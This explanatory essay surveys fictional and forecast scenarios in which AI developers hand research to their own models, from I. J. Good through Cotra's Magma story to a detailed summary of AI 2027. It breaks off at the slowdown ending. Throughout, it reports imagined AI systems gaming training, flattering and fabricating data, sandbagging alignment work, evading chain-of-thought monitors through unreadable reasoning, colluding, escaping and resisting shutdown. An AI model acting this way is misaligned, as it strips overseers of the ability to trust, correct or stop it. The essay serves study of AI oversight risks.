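# Scenarios of AI developers automating their own research staff

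## What an AI developer's research staff do, and what handing it over means

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ researchers and engineers to make each new model better than the last. This work is usually called AI R&D. Since about 2023, the developers have also used their own models for some of it, at first for snippets of code and later for whole tasks. Forecasts, essays and short stories describe where this could lead. In most of them, the staff pass coding to the models, then experiments, then the choice of what to study, until people mainly watch results come in. "Handover" here means this transfer of research work from employees to the developer's own models.

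The best-known version is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. Like many writers on the subject, they expect the handover to set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that progress keeps accelerating. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a split between observers who expect full automation and those who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

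### The work

Published lists of this work vary in detail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides it into engineering and research. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, has six categories containing more than sixty tasks. Four categories are enough to follow a handover: writing code, running and reading experiments, choosing research directions, and deciding what is safe to train or release. They differ in how much labour, judgement and experiment compute they need. Experiment compute is the computing power a developer has for testing research ideas, as distinct from training or serving its models.

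Writing code takes the most time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their accounts suggest that forming hypotheses is vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging are just as important and much slower, even for senior people. One of them had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that saves computing by having a model compare only some parts of its input with one another. Writing code, as opposed to running it, uses little experiment compute. It requires mostly local judgement, though this is not always easy. Another interviewee singled out bugs that produce wrong numbers without raising an error. Eight people are a small sample, and they spoke before coding agents worked well, so their answers are most useful as a picture of the job before the handover.

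Experiments use much of the computing power. A typical one trains a model with some change and compares it with a model trained without the change. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. This is an outside estimate for one company in one year. Staff have to spread a large run over many machines and watch it for signs of failure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that this takes rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Staff then have to interpret the results. One of Owen's interviewees asked whether, when an agent implements a method from a paper and reports failure, the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake.

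Choosing research directions takes little time and almost no compute, but it determines how everyone else uses their time and compute. Training is so expensive that it constantly limits how many ideas researchers can test. Some staff at the big developers are known to be better than their colleagues at picking experiments that succeed, though nobody does so consistently, according to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. Research taste is the common term for this skill at choosing what to study, which experiments to run and which results to pursue.

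Deciding whether a model is safe to train further or release also takes little labour, but gathering the evidence takes a good deal, because staff must build and run tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, a category much wider than release decisions. Unlike the staff's other work, this decision can't be settled by a score, because a model can pass every test and still behave differently in use. A wrong decision may also harm people outside the company.

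### One project, handed over in stages

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The steps in between match the order of the handover in most scenarios fairly well. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model learns faster if its training examples run from easy to hard.

With an assistant (2 on the scale), she does the project herself. She asks a chatbot for a function that sorts examples by difficulty, pastes it into her own code, starts the runs and reads the curves. Once she can delegate a task (3), she tells an agent (a model that can run code and use tools on its own) to sort the data, train one small model on the sorted version and one on a shuffled version, and report both scores. She works on something else while it runs, but she still checks the code and decides what the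 scores mean. The "research intern" that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces is roughly at this level. OpenAI defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

More agents then join the work. One tries a different measure of difficulty, another tries a larger model, and several repeat the comparison to check whether the gain was luck. The researcher spends her day reading their summaries, stopping weak experiments and approving strong ones. This is close to Epoch AI's level 4, where AI leads and a person supervises. In AI 2027, every researcher at the fictional company OpenBrain becomes the manager of a team of AIs.

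In an AI-run project, she supplies only a goal and a way to measure progress, such as finding a cheaper way to reach a certain test score, and the easy-to-hard idea may come from a model. In an early case that Anthropic published in April 2026, its agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the case is a better example of the working arrangement than of a research advance.

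At the end of the sequence, the models also set the goals. The easy-to-hard method is now one of hundreds of changes in the next model, and the researcher learns about it from a report. Mint reports that Anthropic has not reached this level in any part of its R&D that it measured. By March 2028, OpenAI wants an automated researcher that Fortune (2026) describes as able to set its own research questions. Even so, some monitoring is already in place. Mint reports that a system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

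A developer moves through these stages task by task. It can be at stage 4 for one task and stage 1 for another, so Epoch AI rates the tasks separately. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like human research. Some tasks, such as writing a memo of key takeaways for colleagues, could then disappear without any model taking them over.

### Why developers start with their own research

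AI developers already employ people who do AI research, know what good work looks like and can tell at once when a tool fails them, whereas a company that wants to automate accounting has to learn accounting first. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that researchers do much of their work by typing on a keyboard, so a developer can record its own staff's actions and train models to imitate them.

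The same essay argues that many research chores, such as looking for bugs, spotting anomalies in data or monitoring runs, come with clear ways to generate examples and rewards. Such tasks suit current training methods, which work best when a computer can score the answer. One of Anthropic's regular tests can be scored this way: a model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks.

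The third reason is feedback. A better tool for AI researchers can earn money, as one for accountants would, but it also speeds up work on the next tool. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* claims that, to a first approximation, developers have no reason yet to automate anything else except to raise capital or earn money. The need for money is a large exception for companies with enormous computing bills, and coding agents are both a research tool and a product. But the developers' stated plans agree with the essay's main point. OpenAI adds another motive, that an automated researcher could also work on safety.

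Some of this work is easier to automate because its results are easier to score. In AI 2027, AI systems' research taste lags behind their coding because feedback on taste takes longer to arrive and there is less data to learn from. Chan and colleagues raise a similar worry about safety research, where progress is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. The reasons for automating research first are therefore strongest for coding and weakest for decisions about what is safe.

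### Terms for speed and for control

Coding uplift is easy to confuse with the progress multiplier. Coding uplift is how much faster programming tasks get done with AI help. The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week with AI help yields as much progress as a week and a half without it. AI 2027 uses the progress multiplier throughout, which takes everything into account, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

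Coding uplift is usually larger than the speedup of the whole project. If coding takes up half of a ten-week project, an uplift of 5 cuts the coding from five weeks to one, and the project takes six weeks instead of ten, a multiplier of about 1.7. In general, if coding is a share *p* of the time and the uplift is *u*, the multiplier is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*u*), a formula known as Amdahl's law. When *p* is one half, the multiplier can never exceed 2, however fast the coding becomes. The formula assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, which is one of the points on which the scenarios differ.

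The multiplier also measures relative speed. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the research reached diminishing returns and physical limits, perhaps after five to ten halvings. A very large multiplier can therefore produce a few weeks of rapid progress followed by a plateau.

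A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the standard series of these measurements. AI 2027 extrapolates the series to predict when its "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task that a developer's best engineer does, but faster (in a thirtieth of the time, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*) and cheaply enough to run many copies. Epoch AI objects that the tasks behind the series leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

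One way to keep control of an AI agent is to have people or other models check its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. If an agent writes "the method failed on two of three datasets, so I will report the third", a reader can catch the problem before the report goes out. This works only as long as the text reflects the reasoning that produces the agent's actions.

A misaligned model is one whose aims differ from those its developer meant to give it. An agent that edits the scoring script because its training has left it aiming at high scores is misaligned, whereas one that sorts the training data the wrong way round has made a mistake. Misalignment varies in degree. In the August 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described a progression from models that sometimes act against human goals to models that actively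 pursue different ones.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it. A similar working definition is that meaningful oversight requires that people can follow what the AI researchers are doing, would notice serious misconduct, and can still stop or redirect the work. In the easy-to-hard project, people can follow the work if someone on the staff can explain why the method went into the next model. They would notice misconduct if a review turned up the edited scoring script. They can stop the work if they can halt the run and remove the method, and if managers are willing to accept the delay. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Chan and colleagues add that a company may have the experts and monitoring tools for oversight and still forgo it, to save money or through negligence.

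### Forecasts, scenarios and cautionary stories

A forecast attaches a probability or a range to a claim that events can later prove right or wrong. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers. It gives a 15% chance that the gap is zero. If the gap isn't zero, its median estimate is four years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

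An illustrative scenario follows a single path in detail. Its authors stand behind the general shape but expect most of the particulars to be wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted AI 2027 to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that it gave the specific goals it chose for the AIs only a 10% or 20% chance, as he remembered it. He also explained why writing down the most likely event for each month would mislead. If the chance of something extreme happening is 3% in any given month, it probably won't happen in that month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. Readers do mistake scenarios for forecasts. In November 2025 the team added a note to AI 2027 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later.

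A cautionary story claims less about the future and can still be useful. Its author only needs to persuade the reader that a chain of events could happen and would be bad, and may have no view on when it would happen or how likely it is. The story fails if one of its steps could not happen, for example if the fictional staff overlook something that any real team would catch, but it is not refuted when a date passes without the events occurring.

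## Stories before 2024 of a developer's own model taking over its research

The idea that machines could take over designing machines is older than any of today's AI developers. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

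Good had worked on the idea for some years before his 1965 paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, leading to either utopia or human extinction, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1962 he had noticed that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control. He still didn't want to wait, and the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

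The argument supports the idea that the machine could design a better one, but doesn't establish how much better or how soon, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. It also starts from a machine that already beats everyone at everything, whereas a developer can start handing over work much earlier, to a model that is good at only some of it. Later writers had to decide who would hand over the work and why.

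### A secret team and its machine

The physicist Max Tegmark based the opening story of his book *Life 3.0* on Good's argument, and the magazine Nautilus ran the story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). In the story, a chief executive handpicks a small group, the Omega team, inside a large technology company. The team has read Good and makes its AI, Prometheus, extraordinary at one task, programming AI systems, reasoning that it could then teach itself everything else.

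The team hands all of its AI design work to Prometheus on a single Friday. At nine in the morning, Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at designing AI, but vastly faster. It finishes its first redesign by ten, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded the team's benchmarks. Each version takes about an hour, including training and testing, although such work normally depends on long experiments. To improve the hardware, the team hires scientists and gives them reports written by Prometheus but presented as the work of colleagues at other sites. Getting much better computers this way takes two years, because progress now depends on how quickly people can understand what they are told to build.

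The Omegas can see benchmark scores and whatever messages Prometheus sends to one computer they control. They can't fully understand the programs it writes, and they don't know how its goals will change as it redesigns itself, so they keep it off the internet and run its code in sealed virtual machines. In the story, these precautions keep Prometheus under control, and the Omegas use it to take over the world. But according to *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, Tegmark insists that the machine would sooner or later get loose.

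### A software market that automates itself

In 2021 two writers set their stories among existing companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of larger models, chatbots and AI propaganda. It stops in 2026, before any developer has handed its research to a model, so it matters here mainly for its method. Kokotajlo hoped others would write similar stories, and he welcomed Edouard Harris's *AI takeoff story: a continuation of progress by other means* as exactly what he had in mind.

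Harris assumes the scaling hypothesis, roughly the idea that making an AI bigger is enough to make it smarter. In his story, AI first takes over writing articles and making videos for social media. Google then trains a model that produces simple business software from a written description, and sells the software far below the usual price. Established software companies start crash programmes to automate their own coding, because developers' salaries are their biggest expense. At this stage they are responding to a cheaper competitor, and nobody is trying to start an intelligence explosion.

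OpenAI can't keep up with its rivals' spending on computing power, so it sells itself to Microsoft and begins training a model called Codex 4, using more than $10 billion of compute. Codex 4 is meant to help researchers solve the alignment problem of how to avoid building misaligned models. The team thinks this is urgent because secretive hedge funds are said to be building ever larger models.

In Harris's story, the staff oversee the model far more closely than Tegmark's team did. They quarantine it and cap its computing power. Specialists read samples of its code as it trains, and any of them can stop the run over the slightest anomaly without having to justify it. Training pauses for a manual review after every tenth of a pass through the data, and resumes only if every senior engineer on the alignment team agrees. These precautions make the project about ten times as expensive, but the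 world still ends soon afterward.

The planned handover never happens, and Codex 4 delivers no alignment research before the end. An early draft let it suggest changes to its own code during training, but Harris removed this after an exchange with Kokotajlo. He had decided that a system that learns how to learn is already redesigning itself in some sense, so a separate mechanism was redundant.

Several readers complained that the story skips the step between a supervised training run and the end of the world. Harris replied that he had left it vague on purpose because he was reluctant to publicise how he thought things would go wrong. He also thought it more plausible that a less cautious company would get there first. The objection still matters, because without that step a reader can't tell which of the precautions failed or whether a better one would have helped. The story does give a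 plausible account of how a careful team ends up training such a model in a hurry.

### One researcher's overnight run

In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, studies software that searches for better learning algorithms by trial and error. A reviewer wants error bars on his results, so he starts one more run and goes out for the evening in San Francisco. The run is just small enough to avoid an international reporting rule that would have required a month's notice and an ethics board review. Nobody in the story decides to hand the research over to a model.

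In one story, a search for better model designs finds a large improvement at three in the morning. Nobody is watching, and an observer would be unlikely to notice its significance because, averaged over all the tasks, it appears as "merely a little bump" in the logs. The usual tools for interpreting a model's internal workings leave much of its behaviour unexplained. In little more than a week, the model escapes the company's control, does more research on how AI systems scale than people ever have, and trains a far more capable successor, while the researcher argues with strangers online.

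Branwen's story also includes a system that people do supervise, which a national laboratory has built from many small models. None is as capable as a person, and they have to communicate in language that people can read. The builders sometimes put a person in a model's place to block hidden messages. These safeguards make the system trustworthy but very slow. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, since the people who guarantee the system's safety are also its bottleneck. When the system does raise the alarm, the managers who read it only have the authority to check whether it is false, so they begin a second run and another audit, and by then it is too late. The takeover depends on a long series of lucky events for the model, but the trade-off between speed and checking doesn't depend on any of them.

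### Magma and its model Alex

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote the most explicit of these accounts in 2022. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* illustrates its argument with a story in which a company called Magma trains one model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Magma uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Some of Alex's scores come from automatic tests, but many come from people judging its work.

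Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this way of training keeps working as models grow, and that the company takes only basic precautions against a takeover. She explores what would happen if the first and last assumptions were true, without claiming that they are.

In Cotra's scenario, Alex comes to understand before the handover that it is a model in training and that people with particular blind spots set its scores. In most cases it scores best by doing good, honest work, but in some it scores better by confirming evaluators' false beliefs or neglecting things they don't check. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever looks best, which Cotra calls playing the training game. When Magma's staff catch bad behaviour they train it away, until Alex passes every safety test they can devise. An honest model would pass too, so the staff can't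 tell from the tests which kind they have.

Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to work on R&D, including chip design and AI research. Each copy works many times faster than a person. Their discoveries make Alex cheaper to run, earn money for more hardware and improve Alex itself, which gives Magma more or better researchers. Cotra thinks this could pack decades of innovation into months.

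Unlike Good and Tegmark, Cotra describes in some detail what the staff lose. Magma's researchers become "increasingly lost" in their own datacentre, like someone from 1700 trying to follow a speeded-up film of the next three centuries. They still score Alex's work, but they can no longer judge individual decisions, so they rely on crude measures such as whether profits are rising. By then Alex has written almost all the software they would use to investigate. In the terms of the previous section, people can no longer follow the work or notice serious misconduct, even if they can still stop it for a time. At some point the copies of Alex have more to gain from taking control than from continuing to please their evaluators. If they try too early and Magma catches them, the obvious response is to penalise the attempt, which Cotra expects would teach them to be more patient.

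The main dispute is whether training would produce such a model. Some people told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy for a model to learn, and that training might settle on it even if it scored slightly lower. She finds it risky to bet that training powerful enough to create Alex would leave honesty in place when it keeps lowering the score. Neither side could settle this by watching ordinary models, since both would expect bad behaviour to fall steadily.

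The handover is sudden partly because Cotra simplified the story, keeping the rest of the world's research at its normal pace until the day Magma deploys Alex. She thinks it more likely that a company would already have automated parts of its R&D with weaker models, over years, with no clear line between training and use. She isn't convinced that this would be much safer, but it would give the staff time to learn from earlier failures, which they don't have in her story.

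### A race between real companies

Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, from December 2023, sets the handover at named companies in 2024. The story is a briefing in January 2025, in which a scientist explains to the head of a new federal institute how an AI system called ALICE got loose.

In one story, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each find a way in early 2024 to turn language models into agents that steadily improve at any task with a score. OpenAI uses them for marketing, personal assistants and stock trading, while DeepMind also tries them on science. By June OpenAI aims to automate AI research. Its safety staff object but are overruled, and many resign. Others stay, hoping that if OpenAI wins the race it can use its lead to make the first such system safe. In July hackers steal an earlier version of the model, which soon appears on public file-sharing sites, and many more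 companies and countries join the race.

DeepMind gets furthest. In August its models do about half of its AI research, and the scientist says that this doubled the speed of progress. Amdahl's law gives the same doubling if the automated half takes no time. The share then rises to 80% and 90%, and by December progress is dozens or perhaps hundreds of times faster than with people alone. By the same law, 90% automation would make progress only 10 times faster, and a hundredfold speedup would leave people with at most 1% of the original work. So either the staff are doing almost nothing by December, or the models are finding better ideas as well as working faster. The story also rules out two possible limits on speed by assumption. The companies have more computing power than they can use, and ideas are mostly easy to come by, so research taste hardly matters as long as someone can test many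 ideas quickly.

In the story, DeepMind announces in late December that its most advanced model, ALICE, escaped over the weekend. The safety staff had won some real restrictions before the escape, such as keeping the models off the open internet, but their tools for reading a model's internal workings could not detect deception in the largest ones. Even with a 118-page report and interviews with DeepMind staff, government investigators can't determine how ALICE is built, where it is running or all of its goals.

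Mukobi called the story hasty and expected most of its guesses to be wrong. About three years seemed more realistic to him than one, and he thought the main question was how much AI could speed up its own development. The pressure on the companies in his story doesn't depend on the date. Tegmark's team could have switched Prometheus off without anyone outside noticing, but Mukobi's OpenAI has several rivals close behind, and when the employees who want to slow down leave, the research continues.

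## AI 2027: a handover completed within one year

AI 2027 also takes people from managing teams of AIs to being unable to keep up with them in about a year, but it does much more to justify that pace than Mukobi did. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author, working with Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research and founded a policy centre; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style.

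The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Extending trends works less well for 2027, when AI starts to speed up the research behind them, and the team warns that everything from that point on is much less certain.

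AI 2027 treats both the date and the pace of the handover as uncertain. The median forecasts behind it were later than 2027, the year considered most likely, and Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In the scenario, AIs can do most of a research engineer's job at the start of 2027 and are better than people at everything by the end of the year. AI 2027 calls this pace roughly a median guess and says it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower, which gives a range of ten weeks to five years. A reader can therefore accept the order of events and still expect the handover to start later and take much longer.

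### From coding assistant to a company of AIs

The fictional OpenBrain stands in for whichever American developer is ahead, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. By late 2025 OpenBrain is focusing on models that speed up AI research, to stay ahead of its American rivals and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The multipliers in the table are progress multipliers.

| Date | Model | Multiplier | What the staff do | Who checks the AI |
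|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Split their work into small pieces and guide the model through them | Researchers, who look for breaches of the company's written rules |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each manage a team of AIs and choose most of the research | The safety team, which tests for dangerous abilities |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Stop coding, manage the AI teams and supply research taste | People, with Agent-2 doing much of the reading |
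| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Try to keep up with results; only the best researchers still add much | People, Agent-2 and other weaker models |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | "Barely follow along", much like a board of directors | Agent-3, which reports suspicious activity to people |

Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time, so it needs close management. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste, or ability to decide what to study, is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. The researchers become managers in January because they can delegate nearly all of the engineering to Agent-2 but would lose a lot by letting it choose the projects.

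In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One changes how the models reason and remember, which matters mainly for oversight. The other is a better version of a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first uses far more computing power than usual on a problem, by letting the model think for longer or running many copies and keeping only the best answers. It then trains the model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the improved model.

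The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned in a similar way, and the method has worked for years on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, it also works on tasks without a clear answer because the models have become good at judging the quality of work. This assumption is important because a model that misjudged quality would train its successor on its own mistakes, and AI 2027 says little about how OpenBrain would find out.

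The result is Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. But the multiplier only rises from 3 to 4, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit overall progress. OpenBrain keeps its human engineers because they have skills the teams of copies lack.

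OpenBrain then uses its new coders to build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 still lacks. In one kind, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and a set of research challenges, and they score higher for more impressive progress. By June the multiplier is 10, which gives OpenBrain about a year of algorithmic progress every month. It uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% to run experiments. Overall progress is only about five times faster than normal, because about half of it used to come from adding computing power, and the supply of chips is growing no faster than before.

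Most of the staff can't usefully contribute by this point. Some slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them, and others watch the scores rise. The best researchers still contribute planning and taste, but when they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested it thoroughly three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The researchers work in shifts around the clock because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

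AI 2027 estimates that removing all the people in June would slow research by 50%. OpenBrain would still improve its algorithms about five times as fast as human researchers would alone, down from about ten. Most of the remaining staff contribute almost nothing, so the difference comes from a few people and only a few skills. If the AIs learn those skills, people will have little left to do.

By September, each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Research progress is only 50 times faster, because the copies share a limited supply of chips for experiments. According to a footnote in AI 2027, speeding up research more than about 25 times requires much better research taste than the best people have. When chips are the limit, researchers can only go much faster by choosing better experiments and learning more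 from each one.

AI 2027 also describes four milestones in the year. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The superhuman AI researcher arrives in August and can do all the intellectual work of AI research as well as the best people, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The superintelligent AI researcher arrives in November and is vastly better at AI research than any person. In the race ending, one of the story's two endings, artificial superintelligence follows in December and is much better than the best person at every intellectual task. The multipliers at these milestones are 4, 25, 250 and 2,000.

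AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers alone would need, then shortening that time to allow for AI help. The step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes five months in the scenario, compared with a median estimate of four years for humans alone, which implies that AI help speeds up research by an average factor of about 10. The fast handover therefore depends on these speedup factors as well as on the AIs' abilities. If the factors were a fifth as large, the step would take about two years.

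### How people lose track of the work

OpenBrain can't directly check what goals its models have. It writes a document of rules and principles, the Spec, and trains each model to follow it, but it can only watch how the model behaves. This works tolerably well with Agent-1. The model often flatters its users and sometimes hides evidence of failure in staged tests, but it is weak enough for people to manage, and they can read its reasoning.

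The second breakthrough of March 2027 lets the model reason without writing its thoughts down as text. Current language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To reason for a long time, they have to write their intermediate steps down as tokens and read them back. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. OpenBrain finds an efficient way to feed this internal state back into the model, which passes along more than 1,000 times as much information at each step. AI 2027 calls the result neuralese. People can't read it, so they have to ask the model for a summary of its thoughts or try to decode them with poor tools.

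Meta researchers had described a version of neuralese in 2024, but AI 2027 reported no known use of it in leading developers' best models. It suggested that this was because neuralese wastes computing power during training. When a model trains on existing text, it can practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because all the words are already there. With neuralese, it must finish each step before starting the next. AI 2027 expected the gains to outweigh this inefficiency by April 2027. It also described other ways developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. Models might learn an artificial language that is more efficient than English, or developers might train the visible reasoning to look good, which could teach the models to hide messages in harmless-looking text.

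The move to neuralese is one of the least certain steps in the scenario, as AI 2027 acknowledges. It says the first AIs to automate AI R&D may still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". A reader who doubts this step can still expect the human staff to fall behind, because the speed of the handover doesn't depend on neuralese alone.

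By April 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. OpenBrain keeps the workload manageable by giving much of the checking to Agent-2, but this means a weaker model is monitoring a stronger one. Agent-2 might give Agent-3 an experiment to run, wipe Agent-3's memory, and then present the same problem in different words. If the answers differ, Agent-2 reports this to a person. The safety team also sets traps, for example by telling Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave.

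Agent-3 still learns to make itself look good. It flatters people, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results seem exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, because the model has become either more honest or better at lying. It passes the honesty tests on machine learning tasks with checkable answers, but on other questions it tends to tell people what they want to hear. AI 2027 classes it as misaligned but not hostile, since it isn't working against the company.

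Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the small part meant to reward honesty also rewards convincing falsehoods unless someone can check them. Agent-4 comes to want to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Agent-3 is supposed to watch it and reads every line of code it writes, but finds Agent-4's neuralese as hard to read as people find Agent-3's. According to a footnote, with 1% of all computing power and a monitor that needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run, OpenBrain could check only about a tenth of Agent-4's processing steps. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, because it is the best hacker available.

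In AI 2027, few outsiders can help because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for internal use. In early 2027, only a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as external deployment only, so the institute learns nothing. When OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 in July, outside evaluators get it a week before the release.

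OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes, which are trained to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity, also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. In separate experiments, researchers deliberately build misaligned models and find that their methods would not reliably catch or correct the misalignment.

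None of this proves that Agent-4 is plotting. The probes give false alarms, noise can have odd effects, and the deliberately misaligned models show only that such a problem could go unnoticed. Agent-4 behaves well in tests because it recognises them, as they are shorter and simpler than its real work. The safety team at OpenBrain still has real grounds for suspicion and writes a memo about them, unlike Cotra's fictional staff at Magma, who had only clean test results. AI 2027 is optimistic in letting the team find this evidence, since a footnote calls it "very plausible" that a real company would catch nothing at all.

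By September, people can barely follow the research. They have noticed possible misconduct but cannot prove it, though they can still switch Agent-4 off. The safety team asks the company to do this and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. The leadership hesitates, mainly because China stole Agent-2 in February and DeepCent is now two months behind.

### One vote and two endings

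In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is outraged, and the US government, which was already worried about OpenBrain's power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Researchers who want to stop using Agent-4 argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project relies on a system that may be hostile. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

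The story then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would change the outcome.

#### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 carries on more carefully. Its main job is to design its successor, so it faces a version of OpenBrain's own problem, how to build a more capable AI that shares its aims. Agent-4 has 300,000 superhuman researchers to work on this, while OpenBrain has about ten people with experience of the problem. Much of the research is the same whether the successor will serve the Spec or Agent-4, so Agent-4 can do most of it openly. When people ask for explanations, it tells them the work is too complicated for them and makes its answers needlessly confusing.

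The successor, Agent-5, starts work inside the company in November. People can still read all of its code but can't understand it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, partly because running the older and more expensive Agent-3 is hard to justify. Agent-5 also gives the committee the reassurance it is looking for, including a tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy.

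In December people can probably still shut Agent-5 down, and AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 sees no need to hurry. It becomes a trusted adviser to the government, helps run a huge expansion of robot factories, and in 2029 makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart under cover of a peace agreement. In 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The handover is long over by then, and the catastrophe results from what people allowed the AIs to do outside the company.

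#### The slowdown ending

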